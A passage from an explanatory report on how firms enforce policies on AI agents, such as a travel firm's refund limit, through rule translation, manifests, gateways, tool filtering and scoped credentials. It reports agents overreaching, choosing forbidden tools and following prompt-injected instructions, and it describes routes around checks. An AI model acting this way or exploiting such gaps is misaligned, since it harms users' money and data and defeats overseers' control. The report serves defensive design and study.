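Guards of this kind also can't detect when an agent fails to do something it should. IBM's paper acknowledges that if the policy requires a cancellation and the agent never calls the tool, no guard runs. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes software that handles such duties for an in-car assistant. Under one rule, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close any window that is more than 20% open. The software translates this into a lookup of the window positions, a comparison with 20%, and a required call to close each window above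 that limit.

### Rules that don't work, and rules that work wrongly

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted how often a language model makes mistakes when translating policies into rules. Their system extracted 79 candidate rules from the airline policy and 53 from tau²-bench's retail policy. Of these, 29 airline rules (37%) and 7 retail rules (13%) could not work as written. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have served anyone. Software can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the rule with the list of tools, without understanding the policy.

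An error in a rule for a telecom company was harder to catch because the rule was well formed. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The extracted rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old transcripts, which showed that the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. A firm about to deploy its first agent can't run this check because it has no such transcripts.

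After these repairs, the airline rules cut violations from 66.3% of the agent's changes to 2.6%. In retail, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and task success did not fall significantly in either domain. The 66.3% figure assumes that, under the policy's confirmation requirement, a customer's "yes" covers only the first of the changes the agent has just announced. If it covers all of them, the starting figure is 36.8%. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses for which the system had produced no rule.

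Rules can misstate a policy even when software is proved to enforce them. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft rules in the proof language Lean, corrected them by hand, and proved that their software allows a call only if the Lean rules permit it. Agents without this guard made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, while agents with it made none. Yet when a language model judged the same conversations against the original written policy, it still flagged 5.6% of the guarded ones, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. Some of these flags are probably the judge's mistakes, but the Lean rules cover only the part of the policy that can be enforced by checking tool calls, and the proof does not show that the reviewed rules match the policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) similarly translates policies into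 Cedar and checks the rules automatically for syntax errors and contradictions, but a rule with neither can still misstate the policy.

### What does "above 200 euros" mean?

The examples so far were mistranslations of a policy that had a correct reading, but often the text does not determine one. Suppose the travel firm's agent refunds a customer 150 euros on her Lisbon booking on a Monday, then 90 euros on her Rome booking the same day, and then gives her a 60-euro voucher for the trouble with the Lisbon booking. Which of these needs a supervisor's approval?

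| The limit applies to | If vouchers don't count | If vouchers count |
|---|---|---|
| Each refund | None | None |
| Each booking | None | The voucher, which brings Lisbon to 210 euros |
| Each customer, each day | The Rome refund, which brings the day to 240 euros | The Rome refund and the voucher |

The firm wants a supervisor to see any trip on which it pays back more than 200 euros, so it means the second row. Its sentence doesn't make this clear, and whoever writes the check, whether a programmer or a model, can easily pick the first row without noticing the choice. Then every call can pass its check while the total breaks the policy. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) also describes this kind of failure in insurance and other regulated work. The firm may never have decided how to treat vouchers. If it pays them out through a separate tool, a guard on `issue_refund` won't check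 them, so matching the rule to that tool alone leaves them out by accident.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies 17 loopholes in the airline and retail policies of tau²-bench. Some arise because the policy omits a situation or an edge case, others because two clauses conflict or a rule uses an undefined term. The trickiest involve rules that are clear separately but unclear when applied in sequence. For example, the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any customer upgrade to another cabin, so it is unclear whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents tried this and others refused, and Cao considers both responses defensible.

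Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on an ambiguity of this kind. Three models succeeded on them 37% of the time on average, compared with 51% on the other tasks. The next version, tau³-bench, revised all seven tasks but left the policy text unchanged. It sets opposite correct answers for two tasks about upgrading first, although the same clause applies to both.

The retail policy had two ambiguities, but neither affected a task. The retail tools reject further changes to an order once an agent has modified it, so the agent cannot act on the doubtful reading. Cao suggests that ambiguity causes harm when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce, but this is a hypothesis because it rests on only two domains. The travel firm could close its own gap in the same way if its payment system kept a running total, but someone would still have to decide how to treat vouchers.

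Real company policies are probably harder to turn into rules than the policies in earlier benchmarks. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on a retailer's actual policy documents, reports a reading-difficulty score of 11.89 for them, compared with 7.94 to 9.55 for the policies in earlier benchmarks.

### Learning the missing rule from corrections

Choi and colleagues built PolicyBank to close policy gaps through trial runs. They count a gap even if it affects only a single action in a single situation. They call breaking the written rule an execution failure and following a wrong rule an alignment failure. PolicyBank is meant for alignment failures.

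Researchers found three kinds of gap in tau-bench's policies. A list of examples may look complete when it isn't. The airline's insurance, for instance, covers cancellation for health or weather reasons, but the benchmark's answer key also accepts a change of plans. A rule may omit an exception, as when the retail policy allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, although a customer with a broken chair should get an identical replacement. Or a rule may contain a condition that doesn't belong, as in the airline's clause on compensation for delays.

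PolicyBank keeps a set of notes on what each tool may do. Each note records when it applies, what the agent must check first, who is eligible, how to proceed and any lessons from earlier corrections. The agent looks up the relevant notes during a conversation. Afterwards, a second model reads the transcript and a developer's feedback, then adds a note, revises one or makes no change, while the policy document itself stays the same.

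Choi and colleagues tested this on 30 new tasks, three for each of ten original tasks that exposed a gap. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in a single attempt and the share they completed in all four of four attempts.

| Domain and model | Without memory | With PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1%, 0% | 74%, 48% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30%, 9% | 72%, 40% |
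| Retail, Gemini 3 Pro | 31%, 0% | 83%, 55% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47%, 22% | 78%, 67% |

Success on the original tasks stayed about the same or rose slightly. The other gains are large, but the set-up favoured them. Choi and colleagues looked for gaps among tasks that four models consistently failed. Both tested models were among the four, so this choice of tasks partly ensured a low starting point. The new tasks also came straight after the task whose correction they were meant to test.

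The paper's main result is that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap to a "human oracle", an agent given a correct clarification written by a person. That figure is for single attempts by Gemini 3 Pro on the airline tasks, where the oracle reached 90%. Over four attempts the oracle reached 87% and PolicyBank 48%, so it closed only about 55% of the gap.

### Who gives the feedback?

PolicyBank depends heavily on the developer's feedback. When the feedback was only "pass" or "fail", Gemini's success rate on the airline tasks was 31% for a single attempt and zero for four successful attempts in a row. The 74% success rate required feedback explaining what the agent should have done. Choi and colleagues assume that a trusted developer or tester provides this explanation before deployment, and they leave mistaken or hostile feedback to future work.

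Correct feedback can still produce a rule that is temporarily too broad. After the correction about insurance, PolicyBank widened its note so far that the agent allowed an ineligible voluntary cancellation. A later task exposed the error, and the second model narrowed the note. In a real deployment, the agent would have kept granting refunds for such cancellations until somebody noticed.

A more basic problem with the experiment is that its "required policy" is the benchmark's answer key. Choi and colleagues deliberately used cases in which the key contradicts the policy document, and they acknowledge that benchmark maintainers would normally treat such contradictions as errors in the key. One case involves the airline's compensation clause, and Cao concluded that the key reflects one of several defensible readings of that clause. So it isn't clear whether PolicyBank learned what the airline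 wants or what one annotator thought, since the method would work equally well in both cases.

The travel firm could run into the same problem. Suppose a tester sees the agent hold back a 250-euro refund after an airline cancelled the flight, and comments that the customer should have had her money at once. PolicyBank might then record that such refunds don't need a supervisor's approval. The tester may have been speaking for the firm, or may just have felt sorry for the customer. Somebody with authority over refunds should read the revised note before the agent uses it, which is feasible because the notes are short. The notes change only how the agent interprets the policy, so if the firm had a gate on `issue_refund`, it would still hold the payment until somebody changed the gate.

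### When users write the rules

Another way to avoid mistranslation is to let the people whose money and data are at stake write the rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages.

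The participants worked under one of three arrangements. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let 8 harmless actions through and referred the other 10, including all the overreach, to 44 people. In the third, 35 people set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

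People who wrote rules blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those who had the model's help. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 40% and 60% was statistically reliable. Rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. One reason is that the categories were broad. For spending, "never" would have blocked the airport ride they wanted, while "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Before the task, Yan had asked for their preferences on two examples in each category, and when someone's two answers differed, the rule was usually "ask". But broad categories can't be the whole explanation, because 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private data, where every action in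 the study was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing they wanted. They couldn't know that in advance, and may have wanted to keep the choice open.

An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and these participants approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action and 46% in the group with the model. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through only 15. If these participants had approved at the 40% rate, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, the same as the group that decided on every action, so their higher approval rate accounts for the whole shortfall. Why they approved more is unknown. People who chose "never" dropped out of the count, which may have left more permissive people answering the prompts.

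Yan's study covers one scripted day with no real money or accounts at risk. The arrangements differed in several ways, so the result can't be attributed to authorship alone. Yan also assigned some late recruits directly to the rule-writing group, although the result held without them. Because the study excluded people with professional software backgrounds, it provides little evidence of how a company's security administrator would write rules. An administrator has more time and can test a draft, but faces the same choice between a broad rule and a prompt.

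Rules in everyday language also need translation. Somebody has to decide which tools count as "spending money", and Yan tested whether a language model could do it. Three people labelled 120 tools by what they do, and the model then classified the 100 it had not seen. It matched the full set of labels for 69% of them and the main label for 90%. A "never" rule based on the model's labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. (The supervised day used fixed labels, so these errors did not affect its results.)

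Narrower rules might give people an option between "ask" and an unconditional answer. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system that turns each approval into a limited standing permission, for example to search one folder or to send certain files to one recipient. In a study with 16 people, participants granted such permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones in an ordinary interface, and 15 preferred the new system. These results don't establish that the system made them safer. Yan's participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, including the one that allowed the most overreach.

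## Sharing one policy across teams, products and companies

The travel firm's refund check works for its customer-service agent. The firm then opens a phone line for business travellers, with an agent that another team built on different software. The 200-euro limit should apply there too. The firm can copy the file that contains the limit, but whether the copy works depends largely on things outside the file.

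### Why teams keep rewriting the same rule

Microsoft says its customers were patching together classifiers and custom checks throughout their code, and that every team had built some version of the same thing. Some rules sat in prompts, some in application code, and others in the hooks of frameworks such as LangChain or CrewAI, which are code libraries for building agents. Each framework has its own hooks, so a firm that uses three frameworks has to write its refund limit three times. If the limit drops to 150 euros, someone has to find and edit all three, and an auditor who wants to know what the agents may refund has to read three teams' code. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) also warns that permissions kept in prompts can drift as teams add models and tools.

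Policy engines such as Cedar solve only part of this problem. They evaluate requests, but somebody still has to decide when in the agent's loop to send a request, what to put in it and what to do with the result.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026 to standardise those decisions. A firm writes a file called a manifest, which lists its policies, the tools they concern and the moments at which the host consults them. The rules themselves stay in a policy language such as Rego. Adapted from Microsoft's email example, the core of the travel firm's manifest would be:

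```
tools:
  issue_refund: { type: Tool, id: issue_refund }
policies:
  refund_policy: { type: rego, bundle: ./policy, query: data.travel.verdict }
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
    policy: { id: refund_policy }
```

The entries that begin with `$` are paths to the tool's name and arguments in the data that the host sends.

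ACS has eight interception points, and a firm can attach a policy to any of them.

| Point | When the host asks for a verdict | What the travel firm might check |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session starts | Is this agent running the approved configuration? |
| `input` | When a message arrives | Has the customer typed in a card number? |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model gets the conversation | Does it include someone else's booking? |
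| `post_model_call` | Before the host acts on the reply | Does the reply promise compensation? |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Is the refund above 200 euros? |
| `post_tool_call` | Before the result goes back to the agent | Does the record contain a passport number? |
| `output` | Before the customer sees the answer | Does it give another customer's address? |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | How much did the agent refund in total? |

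At each point the policy receives input in a standard form. For a refund of 250 euros it would look roughly like this:

```
{ "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": { "value": { "booking": "LX42", "amount": 250 } },
  "snapshot": { "refunded_on_trip": 0 },
  "annotations": {},
  "tool": { "name": "issue_refund" } }
```

The snapshot holds whatever information the host has about the session, such as the user's role or earlier tool calls. Annotations hold the results of other checks, such as the output of a classifier that looks for personal data.

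The policy can return "allow", "deny", "warn" or "escalate". "Warn" lets the action through with a warning. "Escalate" sends it to a person, and is the third answer that the travel firm's rule needs. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the current documentation, adds "transform", which replaces the content with an altered version, such as one without the passport number. If no approval system is connected, ACS blocks an escalated action. It also denies an action when its own software fails.

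Microsoft demonstrates portability with an agent that may not email people outside the company. A Python program loads the manifest and submits a call to `send_email` with an outside address, and the verdict is "deny". A Node (JavaScript) program loads the same manifest, submits the same call and also gets "deny". This is limited evidence of portability because both programs use the same compiled core and Rego rules, and so were unlikely to produce different verdicts. Both hosts also supply identical data, whereas in a real firm the differences arise in the hosts.

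### Version and adoption

ACS is still in beta, with its manifest format at version 0.3.1-beta, and Microsoft warns that details may change before general release. They have already changed once without a new version number. The launch post includes a sample manifest with that version and describes four verdicts plus separate "effects" for redacting text. *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the project's overview, gives the same version but replaces the effects with "transform".

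There is little evidence that ACS is used outside Microsoft. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) names KPMG and Zscaler as customers and nine other firms, including IBM and CrewAI, as partners. KPMG and the network-security company Aviatrix say they took part in a private preview, and IBM says it has built agents for clients through its experience with ACS. None of the endorsements gives a number of agents, and Zscaler's describes its own products without mentioning ACS. *AgentControlSpecification 0.3.1-beta.0*, the download page of the version for Microsoft's .NET platform, showed 219 downloads of the newest release about a month after it came out, and no popular GitHub project that used it. Known uptake is tiny for something Microsoft pitches as an equivalent of MCP for agent safety, though the Python and Node versions may have more users.

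A plug-in also brings the Agent Governance Toolkit, the larger Microsoft package that contains ACS, to the Strands Agents agent framework. But the sample rules in Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* use a simpler format than the ACS manifest, so the plug-in is weak evidence that the manifest itself is spreading.

A second standard has the same initials. Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* notes that the security company Zenity launched the Agent Control Standard six days before Microsoft's announcement. The standard now belongs to a project of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. According to OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, its controls can also move between frameworks. CIO Influence lists its verdicts as allow, deny and modify, so "ask a supervisor" has no direct equivalent. A firm that adopts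 a standard to avoid rewriting its rules must therefore choose between the two without knowing which will prevail.

### Policy Cards

A manifest specifies when to check an action and which rule to apply. Compliance staff usually also want a record of things such as who approved an exception and what proof the firm keeps. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file format that includes these things. A Policy Card has ten sections, and its rules can allow an action, deny it or require escalation.

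Suppose a manager at the travel firm raises the refund limit to 500 euros for two days during an airline strike. The card records this as an exception, with the manager's name, the reason and a duration of `48h`. The card can also list obligations, which are things the agent must always do under given conditions, such as telling the customer in writing about each refund. It also lists the evidence required for each decision, such as the supervisor's approval number, and how long the firm keeps it. ACS verdicts can carry evidence too, and a manifest has a section for approvals but no dedicated place for obligations or for exceptions that expire.

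Mavračić's main example is a card for a bank's payments agent. The agent may pay up to 2,000 to a known recipient if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is low. A first payment of 1,000 or more to a new recipient must be escalated, and a payment that matches a sanctions list is denied. The bank keeps its logs for 90 days, reviews them every 14 days, and aims to keep violations to at most 1% of payment attempts.

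The card comes with a validator, a program that rejects a file if a section is missing, the dates conflict or a rule uses an unknown effect. The validator checks the form of the rules but not their content. For example, none of the three rules that Mavračić prints covers an otherwise ordinary payment of 500 to a new recipient, because the "allow" rule requires a known recipient and the "escalate" rule starts at 1,000. A payment of 500 to a known recipient from an unexpected location matches both "allow" and "escalate". The printed rules are only a selection, and the full card may settle both cases, but a card could easily pass validation with such gaps or overlaps.

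Policy Cards also lack an enforcement engine of their own. Mavračić suggests that a gateway could apply the rules or that the agent could read its card and obey it. The second option has the same weakness as a system prompt. The paper lists adoption by institutions as future work, along with translation into Rego or Cedar, which would let an engine enforce a card. Its examples are the author's own, and it names no organisation that runs an agent under a card.

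### Moving the refund rule to the phone line

In the travel firm's first product, the Rego rule behind the manifest counts earlier refunds on the same trip:

```
default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}
verdict := {"decision": "escalate"} if {
  input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
  input.policy_target.value.amount + input.snapshot.refunded_on_trip > 200
}
```

The phone team copies the manifest and the rule. Its refund tool is called `reverse_payment`, so the team adds that name to the manifest's list of tools but doesn't change the rule. When a business traveller asks for a 900-euro refund, the host consults ACS before the call. The tool's name doesn't match the rule, so the default applies and the agent pays the refund without a supervisor's approval. The log shows that the check ran properly and returned "allow".

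Other small differences have similar effects. The table shows the results for this file and for a stricter one that denies everything its rules don't cover.

| Difference in the phone product | File that allows by default | File that denies by default |
|---|---|---|
| The tool or its `amount` argument has another name | Every refund goes out | No refund goes out |
| `amount` is in cents | Any refund above 2 euros waits for a supervisor | Any refund above 2 euros waits for a supervisor |
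| The host doesn't send `refunded_on_trip` | Every refund goes out | No refund goes out |

In the last row, ACS, like Agent OS, doesn't treat the missing number as a failure. The sum in the Rego rule has no value, so the default applies. The stricter file is safer because customers will complain about blocked refunds on the first day but won't complain about easy ones.

One way to handle differing tool names is to write rules about kinds of action. TapPass, a small vendor of agent controls, writes its rules for capabilities such as `external_messaging` and uses a catalogue to link each capability to tools such as `gmail.send`. The travel firm could do the same in ACS, because entries in the manifest's tool list accept extra fields. It would mark both refund tools with `capability: refund` and have the rule check that field. The rule would then depend on every tool being marked correctly,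 and in Yan's experiment a language model missed some tools when it did this job. Arguments need a common format too, so the phone product's host should convert cents to euros before it requests a verdict.

The history is harder to fix. ACS stores nothing between checks, which keeps its verdicts reproducible, so the host must supply every fact about the past. Suppose a customer gets a 150-euro refund from the chat agent, then phones and asks for another 150 for the same trip. If each host counts only the refunds its own agent made, both send a previous total of zero and both refunds go through. To prevent this, both hosts have to read the total from the payment system's ledger, but the manifest can't enforce that.

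Labels on data depend on the hosts too. After `look_up_booking` runs, a policy can return a label for the record, such as `customer-4411`. The host can store the label and send it to the policy when the agent later proposes an email, and a rule can then block emails to anyone except customer 4411. This only works in the phone product if its host stores labels and both teams use them the same way. If the phone team labels records by booking number, the rule has no customer numbers to compare. Teams may also define a label like "internal" differently, with one including partner hotels and the other not.

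Finally, every action has to pass through the check. *Agent Control Specification Python SDK*, the guide to the Python version, describes ready-made wrappers for common frameworks. For LangChain, the wrapper around a whole agent checks only what goes in and what comes out, and each tool needs its own wrapper. A team that installs the manifest and wraps the agent but forgets to wrap the refund tool could therefore pay refunds without a check. The package tries to block known ways around the check. In OpenAI's agent software, for example, it checks one way of running an agent and blocks two others. It can't block routes it wasn't written to cover, such as a script with its own password for the payment system. *Tool-Use Binding* (2026), a draft internet standard, would require software that runs an agent's loop to provide a place for the check or to wrap the tools itself.

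The phone team could have found most of these problems with one test on its own system, by requesting a 250-euro refund on a dummy booking to see whether the call waited for a supervisor, then requesting two refunds of 150 euros. Running the copied rule against the first product's sample data would have found none of them.

### Distributing policy inside a firm

Copies of a file also go out of date. An ACS manifest can instead inherit from a parent file, so the travel firm could keep one company manifest and let each product add to it. The company manifest binds the phone team only if the team can't remove the reference to it, so firms also need settings that ordinary staff can't change. The administrator's deny rules in Azure SRE Agent are one example, but users can bypass its "ask" rules.

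*Agent tool governance*, from the documentation of the software-development platform GitLab, describes a similar setting for each tool, with three modes: always allow, always ask and always deny. The setting applies in GitLab's chat, code editor extensions and automated workflows. By default, agents can read without asking but need approval to write or delete. GitLab hides denied tools from the agent so that it doesn't waste steps on calls that will fail. Like other permission lists that match only tool names, this setting can't express the 200-euro limit.

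A second method is a registry, a central list of approved tools or known agents. T-Systems, a German IT company, sorts the tools in its catalogue into five categories, from read-only to destructive, with financial tools near the top of the risk scale. Someone must grant each tool to an agent and can attach conditions. Microsoft's Agent 365 keeps a registry of agents, including those that a firm builds on other vendors' platforms, and shows who owns each agent and which tools it uses. Organisations registered more than 50 million agents in the six months after its launch in May 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). There is no sign of ACS use on that scale, but registering an agent is a much smaller step than putting its tool calls under a common policy. Microsoft is also giving agents from other platforms their own identities, so a firm can revoke an agent's access without affecting the employee's.

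The third method, an MCP gateway, is a server that sits between agents and their tools and passes on only the calls that the firm's rules permit. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* explains that MCP has no component that decides whether a particular call may run. The Agent Governance Toolkit can provide one. AAIF recommends enforcing authorization at the server or gateway, where it applies no matter which model made the request.

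For the travel firm, a gateway would solve the naming problem better than any shared file. The firm would put the payment system behind the gateway with a single refund tool, so both agents would call `issue_refund` with an amount in euros. The payment system should accept only the gateway's credential, or an agent with an old password could bypass the gateway. A gateway would help less with the email half of the rule because, like the email server, it has no record of which bookings the agent has read unless the agent fetched them through that gateway and the gateway logged them.

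### Rules for other people's agents

The travel firm may also want to limit agents that it doesn't run, such as a customer's personal assistant that visits its website to ask for a refund. A clause in the firm's terms of use can't stop a request. At most it gives the firm a legal claim afterwards, usually only if somebody accepted the terms. Machine-readable files can't stop requests either. `robots.txt`, which asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, works only if the visitor's operator respects it. Personal Agent Protocol, a newer scheme at version 0.1, connects a machine-readable file to a sign-in. A company publishes `poppy.json`, which gives the address of its sign-in page and the kinds of access on offer, such as reading an account or changing it. The customer signs in there and chooses what to grant, and the agent receives a token with those limits. The company can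 enforce them because its servers can refuse requests that go beyond the token. But if the assistant ignores the file and logs in with the customer's password, it can do whatever the customer can, unless the firm detects it. Permission to change an account also can't express a 200-euro limit, so the firm still needs its own check on refunds. Other standards for outside agents have a different purpose. *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* (Southern, 2026) reports on a draft that covers how agents find tools online and verify them.

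## Checking tool calls while the agent runs

A customer of the travel firm asks for a 250-euro refund that no supervisor has approved. The firm can try to stop the refund at five points between her message and the end of the agent's task. Different information is available at each point, so checks there catch different mistakes.

| Enforcement point | Information available there | What it can't stop |
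|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The rule's wording and the conversation | The model proposing the refund anyway |
| The list of tools | The agent's identity and role | Misuse of a tool the agent needs for its job |
| The check before the call | The tool's name, the arguments and any history the host supplies | A violation that depends on a fact nobody supplied, or harm in the agent's reply |
| The credential | The account and the permissions attached to it | Any refund within those permissions, whatever the reason for it |
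| The check on the result | The record or receipt that the tool returned | The refund, because the money has already gone |

### Forbidding a tool or removing it

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the first two points. It used 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and Slack, and 200 tasks that each pushed an agent towards a tool outside its job. In one task, someone claiming to be the finance chief asked an analytics agent for an urgent refund of 5,000 dollars. Three models did every task under three arrangements: they saw all the tools with no guidance, all the tools with a prompt that named each permitted one and forbade the rest, or only the permitted tools, because a proxy between the agent and the tools removed the others. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

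| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy filters the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist in the prompt worked well for Llama and poorly for Qwen, but three models are too few to tell what makes a model obey. All three are small, and two date from 2024. The test was also artificial, because the models had to call a tool in every task and couldn't refuse. In a second test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Haiku made no call in 99% of these with only the allowlist in the prompt, so its 11.5% rate in the first test probably overstates how often it would misuse a tool in practice.

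When the agent asks for its tools, the proxy returns only those whose tags match the agent's role, so the model can't select any others from the list. A model might still name a tool it never received, so the proxy checks the role again when a call arrives and blocks the call if the tag doesn't match. Any model would therefore score zero with this proxy, including one that was trying to break the rule.

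"Unauthorised" here only means that a tool comes from the wrong domain, though. The proxy compares tags with roles and ignores amounts, so a payments agent could refund 5,000 dollars without violating anything. The travel firm could hide `issue_refund` from an agent that only answers questions about hotels, but its customer-service agent needs the tool, so the filter does nothing about the 250 euros in that case. Uppala also excludes three threats from the guarantee: a stolen key for signing the agents' identity tokens, malicious tool descriptions in the registry, and an agent that passes work to another agent with wider permissions.

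A filter also does not make the agent use the remaining tools sensibly. With the filter on, Llama still called a tool on 71% of the requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. On ordinary permitted requests, compared with the prompt alone, filtering raised Llama's success rate from 78% to 82% but lowered Qwen's from 61% to 49%, although the proxy never denied a permitted call.

### What a proof about the check covers

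The 250-euro refund needs a check that reads the arguments. The most rigorous version is LeanGuard, the Lean-based guard from Sankar and colleagues. It lets a call through under the following condition:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no part of the check failed)

The last clause makes it fail closed. If the host does not send the total already refunded on a trip, LeanGuard treats the missing number as an error and blocks the refund, whereas the Agent Control Specification uses the policy's default. In LeanGuard, the host also records each approval for an exact call with exact arguments, and the approval works only once, so a supervisor's approval of 250 euros on one booking covers neither 300 euros nor a second payment. Text that the agent reads or writes never counts as an approval.

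The proof behind LeanGuard holds for every written policy and every history, provided that the host reports the facts correctly and that every call with consequences goes through the check. It shows that the enforced policy matches the specified one, but not that the specified policy matches the required one. If the travel firm's rule counted each refund separately, LeanGuard would provably let through two refunds of 150 euros on the same trip.

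Agents completed 72.7% of their tau²-bench tasks without LeanGuard, 68.9% when it denied calls without giving a reason, and 70.9% when its denials named the broken rule and gave a hint. Only the drop to 68.9% is statistically reliable. LeanGuard's benefit was also modest, because the 33 or more forbidden calls that unguarded agents carried out came from 28 of 1,390 conversations. The agents were Qwen models with at most 27 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

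Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions steer the agent. The success rate of attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9% when the instructions came directly in the request, and from 22.3% to 3.8% when they were in material that the agent read. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents in this test had permission to read but not to write, so any task or attack that required a change was bound to fail. The telecom tasks are the fairer test because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

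A check on tool calls also misses harm that the agent can do without making another call. Attacks that did their damage through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. Even a perfect check on `send_email` would not stop the agent from typing the other family's address into the chat, so the travel firm needs to check replies as well.

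### When the rule depends on where a fact came from

LeanGuard's rules work on structured facts, such as an amount or an order's owner. Other rules depend on facts not recorded in any field, such as whether an email address came from the customer or from a document the agent opened. For these rules, *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer narrow questions about the call from a fixed set of answers, and ordinary code applies the rules to those answers. Before deployment, a solver searches for any combination of answers that would let the rules break a stated safety requirement.

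On AgentDyn, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails and web pages, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of runs with ActGov, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% with no defence. ActGov's effect on task completion without attacks varied a lot by model. Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7% of these tasks with or without ActGov, while DeepSeek-v4-pro dropped from 76.7% to 60.0%. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark of the same kind, no attack succeeded with ActGov, and the four models' task completion rates fell by 4 to 14 percentage points.

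ActGov interfered far less with its agents' work than LeanGuard did in the read-only test, but the comparison mostly reflects how well each policy fitted the tasks. Zhang and colleagues refined theirs over ten rounds with human review, using tasks from the same benchmark. When they applied the rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, DeepSeek completed only 10% of its tasks. With rules developed on AgentDyn and applied to AgentDojo, it completed 22%. They say that the rules "maintain absolute safety" in these transfers because no attack succeeded, but this is too generous, since an agent that completes so few tasks gives attacks little opportunity to succeed. The assurance at run time also has a gap, because the solver checks the rules but not the model's answers. If the model wrongly reports that an address came from the customer, the code will apply a correct rule to false information.

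### A credential for one task

A credential without the refund permission would block the 250-euro refund, but a customer-service agent sometimes needs to pay refunds, so firms tend to leave the permission in place. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested an alternative in which a small classifier reads each task's description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The agent receives only those permissions, and only if its department may hold them. For a question about a hotel's check-in time, the agent would receive a credential that can only read bookings.

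Noyan's data set has 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions, compared with giving every task all 15, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The classifier matched Claude Haiku 4.5 on overall accuracy with only 355 million parameters. It decides before the agent opens any outside material, so nothing the agent reads later can widen the credential, though a misleading task description can.

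The 84.4% counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that removed everything would score 100%. The classifier and the department limits together left 23% of the test tasks without at least one permission they required. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for real use: under 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and at least 90% of granted permissions should be correct, averaged over the types. No version met both conditions. The 84.4% also can't be compared with ActGov's 0.7%, because it measures exposure and Noyan's work includes no attacks.

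At the travel firm, a credential limited to one task would help most in conversations that don't involve money. Once a customer asks for a refund, the classifier should grant the refund permission. The check before the call would again have to limit the amount, or the payment system could do so if it can cap what a credential may pay.

### The check on the result

A check on the payment system's receipt can only raise an alarm, because the payment has already gone through. Checking the result is much more useful for tools that read data. When the agent opened the wrong family's booking, the host could have compared the booking's owner with the logged-in customer and withheld the record. The agent would then have had no address to leak by email or in the chat.

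A tool's result can also contain instructions planted by an attacker. Claude Code's "auto mode" scans whatever a tool returns. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, suspicious content still reaches the agent, with a warning to distrust it and keep to what the user asked for. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but the model can still follow the planted instructions, so a firm still needs to check the agent's next tool call.

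### A language model as judge

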